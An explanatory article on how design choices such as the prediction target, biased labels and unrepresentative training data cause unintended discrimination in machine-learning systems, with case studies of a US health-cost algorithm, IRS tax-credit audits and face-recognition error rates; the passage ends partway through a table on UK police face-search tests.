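# Unintended discrimination in machine-learning systems: how design errors cause it and how it is detected

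## What is unintended discrimination by a machine-learning system?

A machine-learning system discriminates unintentionally when it disadvantages a group of people although nobody who built or bought it meant to harm them. Most such systems score people. Hospitals use the scores to choose patients for extra care, employers to sort job applications, banks to decide on loans, and welfare agencies to pick claims for investigation. Algorithmic bias is a wider term. In *Algorithmic Bias*, Birhane (2026) applies it to any disparate performance or outcome linked to race, gender or another attribute, whether the result is unjust or merely inaccurate.

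### The parts of a scoring system

A hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 claims a month, cannot check them all, and wants to find the ones it overpays. It uses two programs. The "trainer" looks for patterns in old claims and produces the "screener", which scores new claims and which most people call the model. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) write in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that people often overlook the distinction between the two programs.

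Before running the trainer, the office chooses a target, the outcome to predict, which here is whether a claim contains an overpayment. It also selects the features, the pieces of information about each claimant that the model may use: age, rent, number of children, and how often the claimant's income changed. The old claims form the training sample. Each one needs a label, the recorded value of the target, such as a note in the case file that the office paid too much. Computer scientists call this supervised learning because the trainer works from examples with recorded answers.

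Kleinberg and colleagues argue that once people have fixed the outcome, the inputs and the training procedure (which for them includes the choice of training data), the screener cannot add bias of its own. If they are right, anyone looking for the source of a disparity should examine those human choices before the code.

The model gives each new claim a score, here an estimated probability of overpayment. The office sets a threshold of, say, 30 per cent and investigates every claim that scores higher. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 claims contain an overpayment, a base rate of 10 per cent, and that the model flags 150 claims. Of those, 60 contain an overpayment and the other 90 are false positives. The 40 overpayments that scored below the threshold are false negatives. A lower threshold would catch more of the 40 but cause more needless investigations. A false negative costs the office money,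 while a false positive can leave a family unable to pay its rent if the office stops payments during the investigation. *Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019), a guide for working data scientists, treats a failure to weigh these consequences as a design fault in its own right.

People born abroad made 200 of the claims and people born in the country made 800. In both groups, 10 per cent of claims contain an overpayment. The model flags 60 claims from people born abroad, 15 of which contain an overpayment, and 90 from everyone else, 45 of which do. The office therefore investigates 30 per cent of claims from people born abroad and about 11 per cent of the rest, although it overpays both groups equally often.

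Suppose also that all 150 flagged claims had the same score, 40 per cent. That score is correct for the claims as a whole, since 60 of the 150 contain an overpayment. But the true figure is 25 per cent for the foreign-born and 50 per cent for the others. The model lacks calibration, the property that a given score means the same likelihood of the outcome in every group. Calibration is one of several measures of fairness, and they can conflict. An office that checked only the overall figure would find nothing wrong. The standard check, running the model on old claims that were not used to train it, might not help either. If the labels on those claims are wrong in the same way, the model will look accurate.

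### Protected groups, treatment and impact

A protected group is a group of people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. US civil rights statutes also cover religion, national origin and age, among other characteristics.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, whether or not dislike is involved. As Kleinberg and colleagues explain, an employer who marks women down because women leave the workforce more often breaks the law even if the statistics are sound. The benefits office would risk breaking the law in a similar way if it gave the model national origin as a feature.

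A rule has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but puts a protected group at a disadvantage. European law calls a similar idea indirect discrimination. For example, a police department that requires recruits to run at a certain speed may turn away more women than men, and it then has to show that the job requires that speed. Lawyers disagree about the purpose of this doctrine. Some see it as a way to catch hidden motives that nobody can prove. Others think that a practice which holds down an already subordinated group needs a strong justification whatever the motive. The disagreement matters for machine learning because a designer known to be honest has little to answer for under the first view but a good deal under the second.

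Low income is usually not a protected characteristic. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out that most non-discrimination statutes apply only to protected characteristics, so a system can sort people in ways that deepen social inequality without violating them. If the office's model wrongly flagged people who pay their rent by the week, they would normally have a claim under such statutes only if they were disproportionately members of a protected group.

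### Two early accounts of where bias comes from

Birhane's article for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science dates algorithmic bias as a full academic field to the late 1990s and includes a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum in the field's history. They sorted bias in computer systems into three kinds. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes, and exists before anyone writes a program. In the benefits office, for example, officers who distrust foreign-born claimants might habitually write their suspicions into the files. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from how engineers work around them. For instance, a name field might cut off long surnames, so that a claimant's records fail to match. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or the society around the system no longer fit the designers' assumptions. A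 model that the office built before a large group of refugees arrived could develop this bias.

The scheme works well for software in general. In machine learning, its categories tend to overlap, because the people who train a system transfer existing attitudes to its scores through technical choices about labels and samples.

Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, an essay that the *California Law Review* published in 2016, went through the building of a model step by step instead. They describe the resulting discrimination as almost always "an unintentional emergent property of the algorithm's use" rather than a programmer's conscious choice. Zuiderveen Borgesius counts five unintentional routes in their account:

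- The definition of the target. An employer who wants "good" workers has to turn that word into something measurable. If it settles on punctuality, people who can only afford to live far from the city centre will score worse, even when they do better work.
- The labels. In the 1980s a British medical school sorted applicants with a program that reproduced the decisions in its old admission files. The people who made those decisions had apparently favoured men and disfavoured applicants with an immigrant background, and so did the program.
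- The collection of the data. Police who patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily will record more crime there, whatever the real rates are.
- The selection of features. A famous university on a CV is cheap to check and may reveal little about skill. Where few members of a racial group attend such universities, an employer who relies on the name will overlook capable people in that group more often.
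- Proxies. A postcode may genuinely help to predict who will default on a loan, and also indicate the borrower's race.

Barocas and Selbst group these slightly differently, putting labelling and collection together under training data. They also discuss masking, in which a prejudiced employer deliberately finds harmless-looking features that stand in for race or sex. In testimony to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) called masking the less pressing worry. One reason they gave was that employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from paying to hide it. Masking has become much cheaper since 2015, so that reason is weaker now. Their other reason, that unintentional cases are likely to be far more common and easier to overlook, holds up better.

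### How to tell a mistake from its look-alikes

The benefits office investigates 30 per cent of foreign-born claimants and 11 per cent of other claimants. This gap could have quite different causes. Perhaps a manager wanted to drive foreign-born claimants away and picked features that would single them out. Perhaps the office overpays foreign-born claimants more often, because more of them hold several short jobs and their income is hard to record. Or perhaps someone chose a bad label, such as every correction to a case file, including corrections that involved no money, like the spelling of foreign names, which clerks often had to fix.

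In the hypothetical office, the equal base rates rule out a real difference between the groups. An actual office can rarely be sure of this, because it usually knows the truth only about the claims it chose to investigate.

A workable test is to treat a disparity as a design mistake if it does not serve the designer's own stated aim, or if another design would serve that aim about as well with less disparity. Suppose the office tries two other designs.

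| Design | Foreign-born flagged (of 200) | Others flagged (of 800) | Overpayments found | Needless investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in use | 60 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Label counts only overpayments | 30 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Different features | 30 | 120 | 60 | 90 |

With the better label, the office finds the same 60 overpayments from 120 investigations instead of 150, so correcting the label saves the office money as well as making the system fairer. A well-known American algorithm had a fault of this general type. It predicted patients' health costs, but hospitals wanted to know their health needs.

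The case for the design with different features is less clear. It finds as many overpayments as the model in use, from as many investigations, and flags 15 per cent of each group, so by the test the original disparity was avoidable. But it also moves 30 needless investigations from foreign-born claimants to other claimants, some of whom may reasonably ask why. That objection does not apply to the better label.

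Outsiders can run comparisons like these if the designer has kept the data. For a firm that hires by algorithm, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking what the disparity would have been if the firm had predicted a different outcome, how its features compare with those its competitors collect, and how its training sample compares with all its past applicants. An auditor could also train a new model on the same materials and see whether it is markedly more accurate than the firm's. They think none of these tests is conclusive by itself, and that the tests depend on a legal duty to store the records, which they want legislators to create.

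The test works only if someone has stated the system's aim, and people can disagree about how much accuracy an office should give up under the phrase "about as well." The test also cannot show that discrimination was unintended, because a model that someone rigged on purpose will usually fail it too. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that trained its model to predict attendance and says it values attendance above everything, though for years it has rewarded something else in its performance reviews and promotions.

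Some disparities pass the test. Women at a firm with a hostile workplace may produce less than they would elsewhere, and a model can predict this correctly without showing that the firm should change the workplace. In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst distinguished models that are "not good enough" from models that are "too good", whose accuracy reproduces an unequal world. If no other design would do the job about as well, a model of the second kind does not seem to be a mistake under the test, though it may still be unjust.

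### Whether "mistake" is an excuse

Some critics dislike the language of error altogether. In 1996 Nissenbaum warned of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society, which *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) restates. One is "bugs", developers' habit of shrugging off responsibility because software always has errors. The others are the large number of people who contribute to any system, the temptation to blame the computer, and an industry that owns its products without accepting liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) finds that all four still make it harder to hold anyone to account for data-driven systems.

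The word "unintended" can make discrimination sound less blameworthy. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*UCLA Law Review*), Katyal (2019) warns that an algorithm's mistake can be ruinous, particularly for the less wealthy, but a few lines later describes designers' oversights as "innocent by nature". That description is generous to the benefits office if it never counted its flags by birthplace, since it could have done so in an afternoon.

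Cause and responsibility are separate questions. Tracing the disparity to a bad label shows what needs repair, but whether the office deserves blame depends on what it could have found out and whether it tried. People who describe unintended discrimination as an error are often strict about responsibility. d'Alessandro and colleagues call failing to test for discrimination the greatest error anyone can make in evaluating a model, and they extend the duty to test from the data scientist up to the executives. Barocas and Selbst told the Commission that an employer can be liable for carelessly defining what its model predicts, even without a bad motive.

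The reply seems right, provided that institutions cannot use ignorance they chose as an excuse. It also stops applying once someone has shown the office its own figures and a label that would let it find the same overpayments with fewer investigations, because keeping the old model is then deliberate.

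## What happens when a system is trained to predict the wrong thing?

A system with the wrong target can be accurate by all the usual measures and still miss the people its buyers wanted to find. The American health algorithm that predicted costs is probably the best-documented case, because outsiders obtained its scores, inputs and label, and the patients' medical records. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes it as typical of a class of commercial tools that, by industry estimates, score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

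### The health-cost algorithm

Hospitals and insurers use the algorithm to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help with coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who will benefit most, and they assume those are the patients with the greatest needs. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, the primary-care doctor received some background data and considered whether the programme would help.

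The researchers examined the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black insured patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm excluded race and used features from the previous year's insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs.

The researchers tested whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. Because a count of conditions is a crude measure, the researchers also looked at laboratory results and vital signs. At equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. Based on earlier long-term studies, the gap in diabetes severity alone implies a difference of about 30 per cent in mortality.

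Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how many places Black patients lost because of this. In a simulation, they replaced White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This increase shows how large the error was, but a better model would not necessarily achieve it, because the swaps used each patient's actual health in the year the algorithm was meant to predict, which cannot be known in advance.

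A simple comparison of selection rates would have missed the problem. Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those above the threshold, so the algorithm selected them at a higher rate than White patients. But they were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients, and the algorithm did not select them often enough to reflect that difference.

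### How an accurate forecast of costs went wrong

The algorithm was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. An audit that used the same label would have passed it, because Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar spending. At the median score, spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

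The problem arose because spending did not reflect illness equally for Black and white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant instead. Black patients had lower spending on inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two sets of causes from earlier research. Poorer patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and child care, even when they are insured. Black patients also seem to get less care because of their interactions with doctors, which may involve trust, communication or prejudice. In a randomised trial in Oakland, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

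In a hypothetical example, Ruth and Dana have the same four chronic conditions, and each needs $10,000 of care a year. Ruth lives near the clinic and gets all of it. Dana has to take two buses and lose a day's pay for every appointment, so she gets only $6,000 worth. A model trained on costs learns that next year's costs will resemble last year's. It correctly predicts $10,000 for Ruth and $6,000 for Dana, so Dana gets a lower score even though she needs the same amount of care.

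The programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000, so Ruth gets a nurse to help with appointments she already keeps, and Dana gets nothing. If Dana's condition worsened while her access to care stayed the same, she would not qualify until she needed $15,000 of care. Patients like Dana are therefore much sicker at the threshold than patients like Ruth, which is the pattern the researchers found at the 97th percentile. More data or a better model would not help, because $6,000 is the correct value of Dana's label.

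Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, state the general condition. Label bias arises when the relationship between the recorded label and the thing it stands for differs from group to group. Let S be the best possible prediction of the label from a person's features and group, Y the outcome the designer really cares about, and A the person's group. The label is biased if, for two groups a and b and some score s,

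E[Y | S = s, A = a] ≠ E[Y | S = s, A = b]

In words, people with the same predicted label differ on average in the outcome that matters, depending on their group. In the example of Ruth and Dana, a score of $9,000 corresponds to a need for $9,000 of care in one group and $15,000 in the other. An inaccurate label alone does not create this difference. If everybody got only 60 per cent of the care they needed, spending would understate everyone's needs but still rank them correctly, so the programme would select the right people.

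Mhasawade and colleagues also give a causal version of the condition, which is easier to check when the outcome comes first and produces the label, as illness produces spending. This version is a test of whether the group still helps to predict the label among people with the same true outcome. For the health algorithm, the $1,801 gap shows that it does. The two versions do not always agree, and the researchers note that deriving one from the other takes further assumptions.

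A common remedy for a model that works badly for a minority is to train a separate model for each group. If the label is biased, this can introduce unfairness directly, because each model predicts the biased label more accurately.

A second label can expose the bias if it depends on the true outcome in the same way for every group. A gap on that label between groups with equal scores then means a gap in the true outcome too. Finding no gap is weaker evidence, since a noisy label can hide one. Obermeyer and colleagues in effect used the number of chronic conditions as their second label, which may also be somewhat flawed. Doctors can only diagnose the patients they see, so if Dana misses appointments, she will get fewer diagnoses as well as smaller bills. In that case, the real gap in health was larger than the recorded 4.8 chronic conditions against 3.8.

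### Changing the label

To find out how much the choice of label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own in the same way, on two thirds of the patients and without race as a feature. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They tested all three on the remaining patients. The table shows the share of each outcome that came from patients each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

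| Label used in training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but none does very badly on the others. The Black share of the group nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom row, but a team that compared the models only on predictive performance might have thought the choice of label was a minor technical matter. The 26.7 per cent is a more realistic guide to what a new label alone could do than the simulated 46.5 per cent.

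Doctors had the final say over many enrolments, but they did not make up for the algorithm's error. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same proportion of patients from each band of scores but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent. The researchers credit doctors with redressing a small part of the bias, but they calculated that a difference of that size could easily be chance (P = 0.83).
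Choosing the patients with the most predicted health conditions within each band would have brought the Black share to 26.9 per cent.

After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the sample, features and training process the same, but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

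Changing one column of the training data produced this large gain. Some of it was to be expected, since the new label includes a measure of health and the researchers judged the result by a measure of health. This was a first experiment, not yet a product. When the study came out, the researchers and the company were setting up an unpaid collaboration to develop better labels for a future version.

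### Whether cost was a legitimate aim

Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice to predict cost reasonable. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might well benefit most. Insurers record spending carefully, whereas health has no single agreed measure. The rest of the field also predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted it, and non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools.

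Choosing total cost as the target, though, seems to have been a design mistake even for a hospital with purely financial aims. Care management raises spending on primary care and help at home to prevent the crises that put people in hospital, so a hospital that wants to save money should look for avoidable costs. The model trained on avoidable costs found 21.5 per cent of them, against 18.7 per cent for the model trained on total costs, and it reduced the disparity by raising the Black share from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent.

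Predicting chronic conditions instead of avoidable costs raises the share of Black patients again, but the model then finds fewer avoidable costs, so a hospital has to decide whether it runs the programme for savings or for health. For some users, the objection is completely right. An insurer that only wants to set next year's budget should predict total cost, and that label cannot be biased, because it is exactly what the insurer wants to know.

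### Tax audits and the choice of what to look for

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faced a similar choice in auditing people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). The credit goes to low- and middle-income workers in about 31 million households and pays much more to those with children. To claim for a child, a worker must be related to the child and live with them for more than half the year. Claimants can underpay their taxes by claiming credits they aren't entitled to or by hiding income. The IRS's main programme for selecting EITC returns to audit looks for wrongly claimed credits. It uses automated rules and risk scores, and has no data on taxpayers' race.

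In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. They did not know most taxpayers' race, so they used first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. They then calculated the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers in two ways. The first method weights each return by that probability. It underestimates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other people with the same names and addresses. The second fits a straight line to the relationship between the probability and the audit rate. It overestimates the gap if people with distinctively Black names and addresses face more audits than others of their own race. Both conditions held among some 2.5 million taxpayers whom the researchers matched to North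 Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

On these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Part of the gap arises because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than most people. But among EITC claimants alone, the ratio was still between 2.9 and 4.4. Differences in underreported tax don't fully explain this remaining gap, because the IRS audited Black claimants at higher rates than other claimants at every level of underreporting.

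The researchers suspected that the problem was what the model was trained to predict. To test this, they needed accurate data on a representative sample of returns, not only those the IRS had selected as suspicious. They used 71,878 audits from the small random sample that the IRS audits for research. Using largely the same features that the IRS has, they trained one model to predict the dollar amount of wrongly claimed credits and another to predict the dollar amount of all underreported tax. Each model selected 1.45 per cent of EITC returns, which matches the real audit rate.

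| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The model trained to predict overclaimed credits nearly reproduced the IRS's own disparity, while the model trained to predict all unpaid tax reversed it. Audits selected by the second model also found more unpaid tax, about $10,200 per audited return compared with $6,000 for the first.

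The explanation is that Black claimants and other claimants tend to make different kinds of mistake. Auditors disallowed at least one child or other dependant on about 27 per cent of Black claimants' returns and 16 per cent of others. One likely reason is that the law does not let people claim an unmarried partner's child, even one they support, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. Such an error cannot cost the Treasury more than the credit is worth. The largest underpayments come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and those people are disproportionately not Black.

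The choice of target explains only part of the racial disparity in audits. With perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed credits, the IRS would have audited 2.31 per cent of Black claimants and 1.23 per cent of others, a smaller gap than the real one. Elzayn and colleagues trace some of the rest to prediction errors that differ by race, and to birth records that more often lack the father's details when the taxpayer is Black. They found no sign that the disparity arose from predicting the dollars overclaimed rather than the chance of an overclaim above a set amount. A model trained on the alternative target, all unpaid tax, errs in the other direction. It picked only 0.45 per cent of Black claimants for audit, but with perfect knowledge of unpaid tax the figure would have been 0.74 per cent.

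Whether the IRS's label was biased depends on the purpose of the audits. If they are meant to recover unpaid tax, overclaimed credits are a proxy that leads the IRS to audit Black claimants too often. The label does match the aim if the audits are meant to stop improper credit payments, and the dispute is then over whether that aim is a good one. Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize credit overclaims over other kinds of noncompliance. But the agency has been under pressure to do so since at least 1997, when the Clinton administration promised tougher enforcement in a deal to protect the credit's funding.

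The new target would also multiply the cost of EITC audits nearly tenfold, because it would raise the share of them that examine returns with substantial business income from 3 to 93 per cent. Auditing such a return costs the IRS about $370 in staff time, against $23 for other EITC returns, most of which it handles by letter. The extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but an agency with a fixed number of trained examiners would probably have to do fewer audits, at least at first.

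### The tax authority's response

The IRS did not dispute the main finding. An early version of the study appeared in January 2023. In May, Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, told the Senate in a letter quoted by LA Focus that the agency was looking at "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims". By September the agency's own work had confirmed the general results, as Werfel (2023) wrote to members of Congress. He promised substantially fewer mail audits of the EITC and similar credits. The IRS had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. It was about to test two other ways of selecting cases and promised to publish the results.

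The IRS did cut the number of audits, but there is much less evidence on the selection models. A year after the letter, the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) called the changes promising but could not establish from the available data whether they would work. The next spring, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), from the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA), reported that the IRS was still testing two new models, had no results, and had not set any goals for measuring success. Fewer EITC audits will shrink the overall racial gap whatever the models do, so a smaller gap would not by itself show that the selection had improved.

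The pressures that favoured the old target have since grown. The Treasury committee blamed part of the problem on official reports of improper payments, which led Congress and government watchdogs to push for more EITC audits. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* that the rate of improper payments on refundable credits rose from 21.9 per cent in 2024 to 26.5 per cent, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. CBS News reported in *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* that the IRS lost thousands of auditors and other staff, and that its audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025. With fewer staff, the IRS will find it harder to switch to audits of business income, which need more time and expertise. In September 2026, Hood (2026) reported in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits were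 still concentrated at the two ends of the income scale.

### Checking the target before a system goes into use

Before choosing a target, a designer could do what both research teams did and train a model on each reasonable candidate. If the models perform about equally well but pick very different people, the choice of target is a decision about who gets help or scrutiny, and someone with the authority to make it should do so knowingly.

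The check needs records of more than one outcome, which many organisations do not have. It also cannot show which target is right, because to judge that, the designer has to know how a value gets into the records. Spending appears in Dana's file only if she reaches the clinic, so anyone who knows the local bus service could have predicted the problem without statistics.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a newer test for a more specific fault, using an idea from psychological testing. A depression questionnaire has discriminant validity if it does not measure something else, such as anxiety. Coston's test checks whether a trained model is predicting something other than what it was meant to predict, ideally before anyone relies on it.

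The designer names one or more permissible outcomes, such as grades, and an impermissible one, such as race. The test converts the model's scores into probabilities for each outcome separately. It then calculates, for each person, how far each probability was from the actual outcome, which is called the loss. The model passes if its losses on the impermissible outcome are reliably larger than its losses on the permissible ones. A pass is evidence that the model is not mainly predicting the impermissible outcome, but a failure is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

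Coston applied this test to a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race, because race was predicted better than any of the three permissible outcomes for 91 per cent of students. A version trained to hide race also failed.

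The result for race is weaker than it looks, because an outcome that is nearly the same for everyone is easy to predict. In this dataset 93 per cent of students are white, so a model with no information about individual students could give each of them a 93 per cent chance of being white and have an average loss of about 0.25 on the logarithmic scale that Coston uses. A similar model would have a loss of about 0.69 on first-year grades, because half the students are above the median and half below. Coston converts the scores separately for each outcome to remove the effect of such differences, but the conversion cannot remove this one.

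A more common statistic in the same study is better evidence for this concern. Given a randomly chosen white student and a randomly chosen non-white student, the model gives the white student the higher score 89 per cent of the time. It ranks a student with above-median first-year grades over one with below-median grades only 63 per cent of the time, although it was trained to predict those grades.

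With race as the forbidden outcome, neither version of the test would have helped much with the health algorithm. Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile and White patients' at the 50th, so the scores carried very little information about race. A designer can also forbid another outcome, and total cost would have been the right one. But a designer who already suspected cost could have directly compared patients' costs with their health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

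## What happens when the training data cover some groups badly?

A system can have exactly the right target and still go wrong for people whom its training data barely describe. "Unrepresentative data" is a loose name for at least four failings, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The hypothetical benefits office could suffer from any of them:

- Too few examples. Seasonal workers make 5 per cent of the claims, and the trainer sees too few of them to learn how their overpayments arise.
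- A sample from a different population. The office trains its model on claims from the capital and uses it in farming towns. The sample contains plenty of seasonal workers, but they are hotel staff and the new claimants pick fruit.
- Selective labels. The office knows whether it overpaid a claim only if somebody investigated it.
- Feedback. This year's model decides whom the office investigates, and those investigations supply the labels for next year's model.

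### How a low average error can hide a high one

Suppose 950 of 1,000 past claims come from people with steady jobs and 50 from seasonal workers. The trainer compares two rules. One flags people whose income changes often, which is a warning sign in a steady job but normal in seasonal work. The other flags people who report changes late.

| Rule | Errors, steady jobs (950) | Errors, seasonal work (50) | All errors |
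|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent income changes | 38 (4%) | 30 (60%) | 68 (6.8%) |
| Late reports | 114 (12%) | 5 (10%) | 119 (11.9%) |

The trainer picks the first rule because it makes fewer errors in total. Its average error rate is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 60% = 6.8%, and seasonal workers contribute only 3 percentage points of that, even though the rule gets 60% of them wrong. If it got every seasonal worker wrong, the average would be 8.8% and the trainer would still pick it.

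With 500 claims from each group, the trainer would choose the second rule, and the error rate for people with steady jobs would triple. Applying each rule to the people it suits would produce only 43 errors in the original sample. A flexible model can do this if its features reveal who does seasonal work. But if 10 per cent of claims contain an overpayment, the 50 seasonal claims include about five, and almost any pattern in five cases could be a coincidence.

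The example depends on the two groups needing different rules. In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when they don't. They took more than 500,000 online applications to open an account at a European bank, about 1 per cent of them fraudulent, and assigned each applicant at random to one of two invented groups. Even when one group held 99 per cent of the applicants, models treated the two groups equally on average. Individual models varied a lot, though, and some disadvantaged the small group while others disadvantaged the large one. Some of that variation is probably measurement error, because a group with 1 per cent of the applicants would contribute only a dozen or so frauds to the test data.

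However, when the researchers kept the groups equal in size but made fraud harder to recognise in one of them, models missed more fraud in that group and also flagged more of its honest applicants. A group's small share of the data is therefore a warning sign, but the harm depends on whether the patterns that work for the majority also work for the minority.

### Face recognition

Collections of face photographs often cover darker-skinned people badly. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. They used photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three Nordic countries. IBM's program got 12.1 per cent of the faces wrong overall, but its error rate was 0.3 per cent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini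 and Gebru could not inspect the companies' training data, but they found that in two widely used public collections of faces, about 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin.

Face recognition, unlike guessing someone's sex, means judging whether two photographs show the same person. A program turns each photograph into a list of numbers, calculates how similar the two lists are, and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, published its first large study of how these errors vary between groups. False positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less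 than 3. With good photographs, most programs had the highest false positive rates for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and the lowest for Eastern Europeans.

Some programs from China showed the opposite pattern. This is the study's best clue that training data matter, since Chinese developers presumably have more East Asian faces to train on. But the study did not examine cause and effect, as the laboratory's Patrick Grother stressed in the press release reprinted in infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex* (2019).

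During training, a face-recognition program learns which differences between faces distinguish people. The proposed explanation is that a program trained on few Ghanaian faces learns less about how Ghanaians differ from one another, so it gives two strangers from Ghana too high a similarity score. NIST's summary page, *FRTE Demographics*, lists under-representation in training images as one possible cause of false positives, which occur even with perfect photographs. False negatives depend more on the camera. For example, poor lighting can underexpose dark skin and a badly adjusted camera can photograph tall people at an angle, and more training data would not be the obvious fix for either problem.

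Accuracy has improved greatly since 2019, but the gaps remain. In a June presentation, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) gave figures for a recent program that compares two photographs at a time. At one fixed threshold, it wrongly matched two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 24,000 comparisons, two Vietnamese men once in 1,600 and two Ghanaian men once in 1,550. If a search made 1,000 such comparisons between a man and strangers from his own country, the chance of at least one false match would be about 4 per cent for a Polish man and 47 per cent for a Ghanaian man.

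Real searches need separate tests because they use stricter thresholds and some do not compare faces one pair at a time. In one test that Grother presented, searches for East Asian women who were not in the database produced a false positive 1 time in 16, compared with roughly 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. These rates are examples, not industry averages. NIST said in its 2019 press release that not every search program had large gaps between groups, and that the most equitable programs were also among the most accurate. Still, Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, found in September that the disparities persisted in NIST's latest results for one-to-one comparison.

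### The tests of British police systems

UK police search for suspects in the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software police use for these searches, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and White women and men. In 3,914 searches, the volunteer's picture was not in the database, so any match above the threshold was false. The table gives the share of these searches that returned a false match. Its second column comes from separate searches in which the volunteer's picture was in the database.

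| Threshold | Right person found | False match: Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
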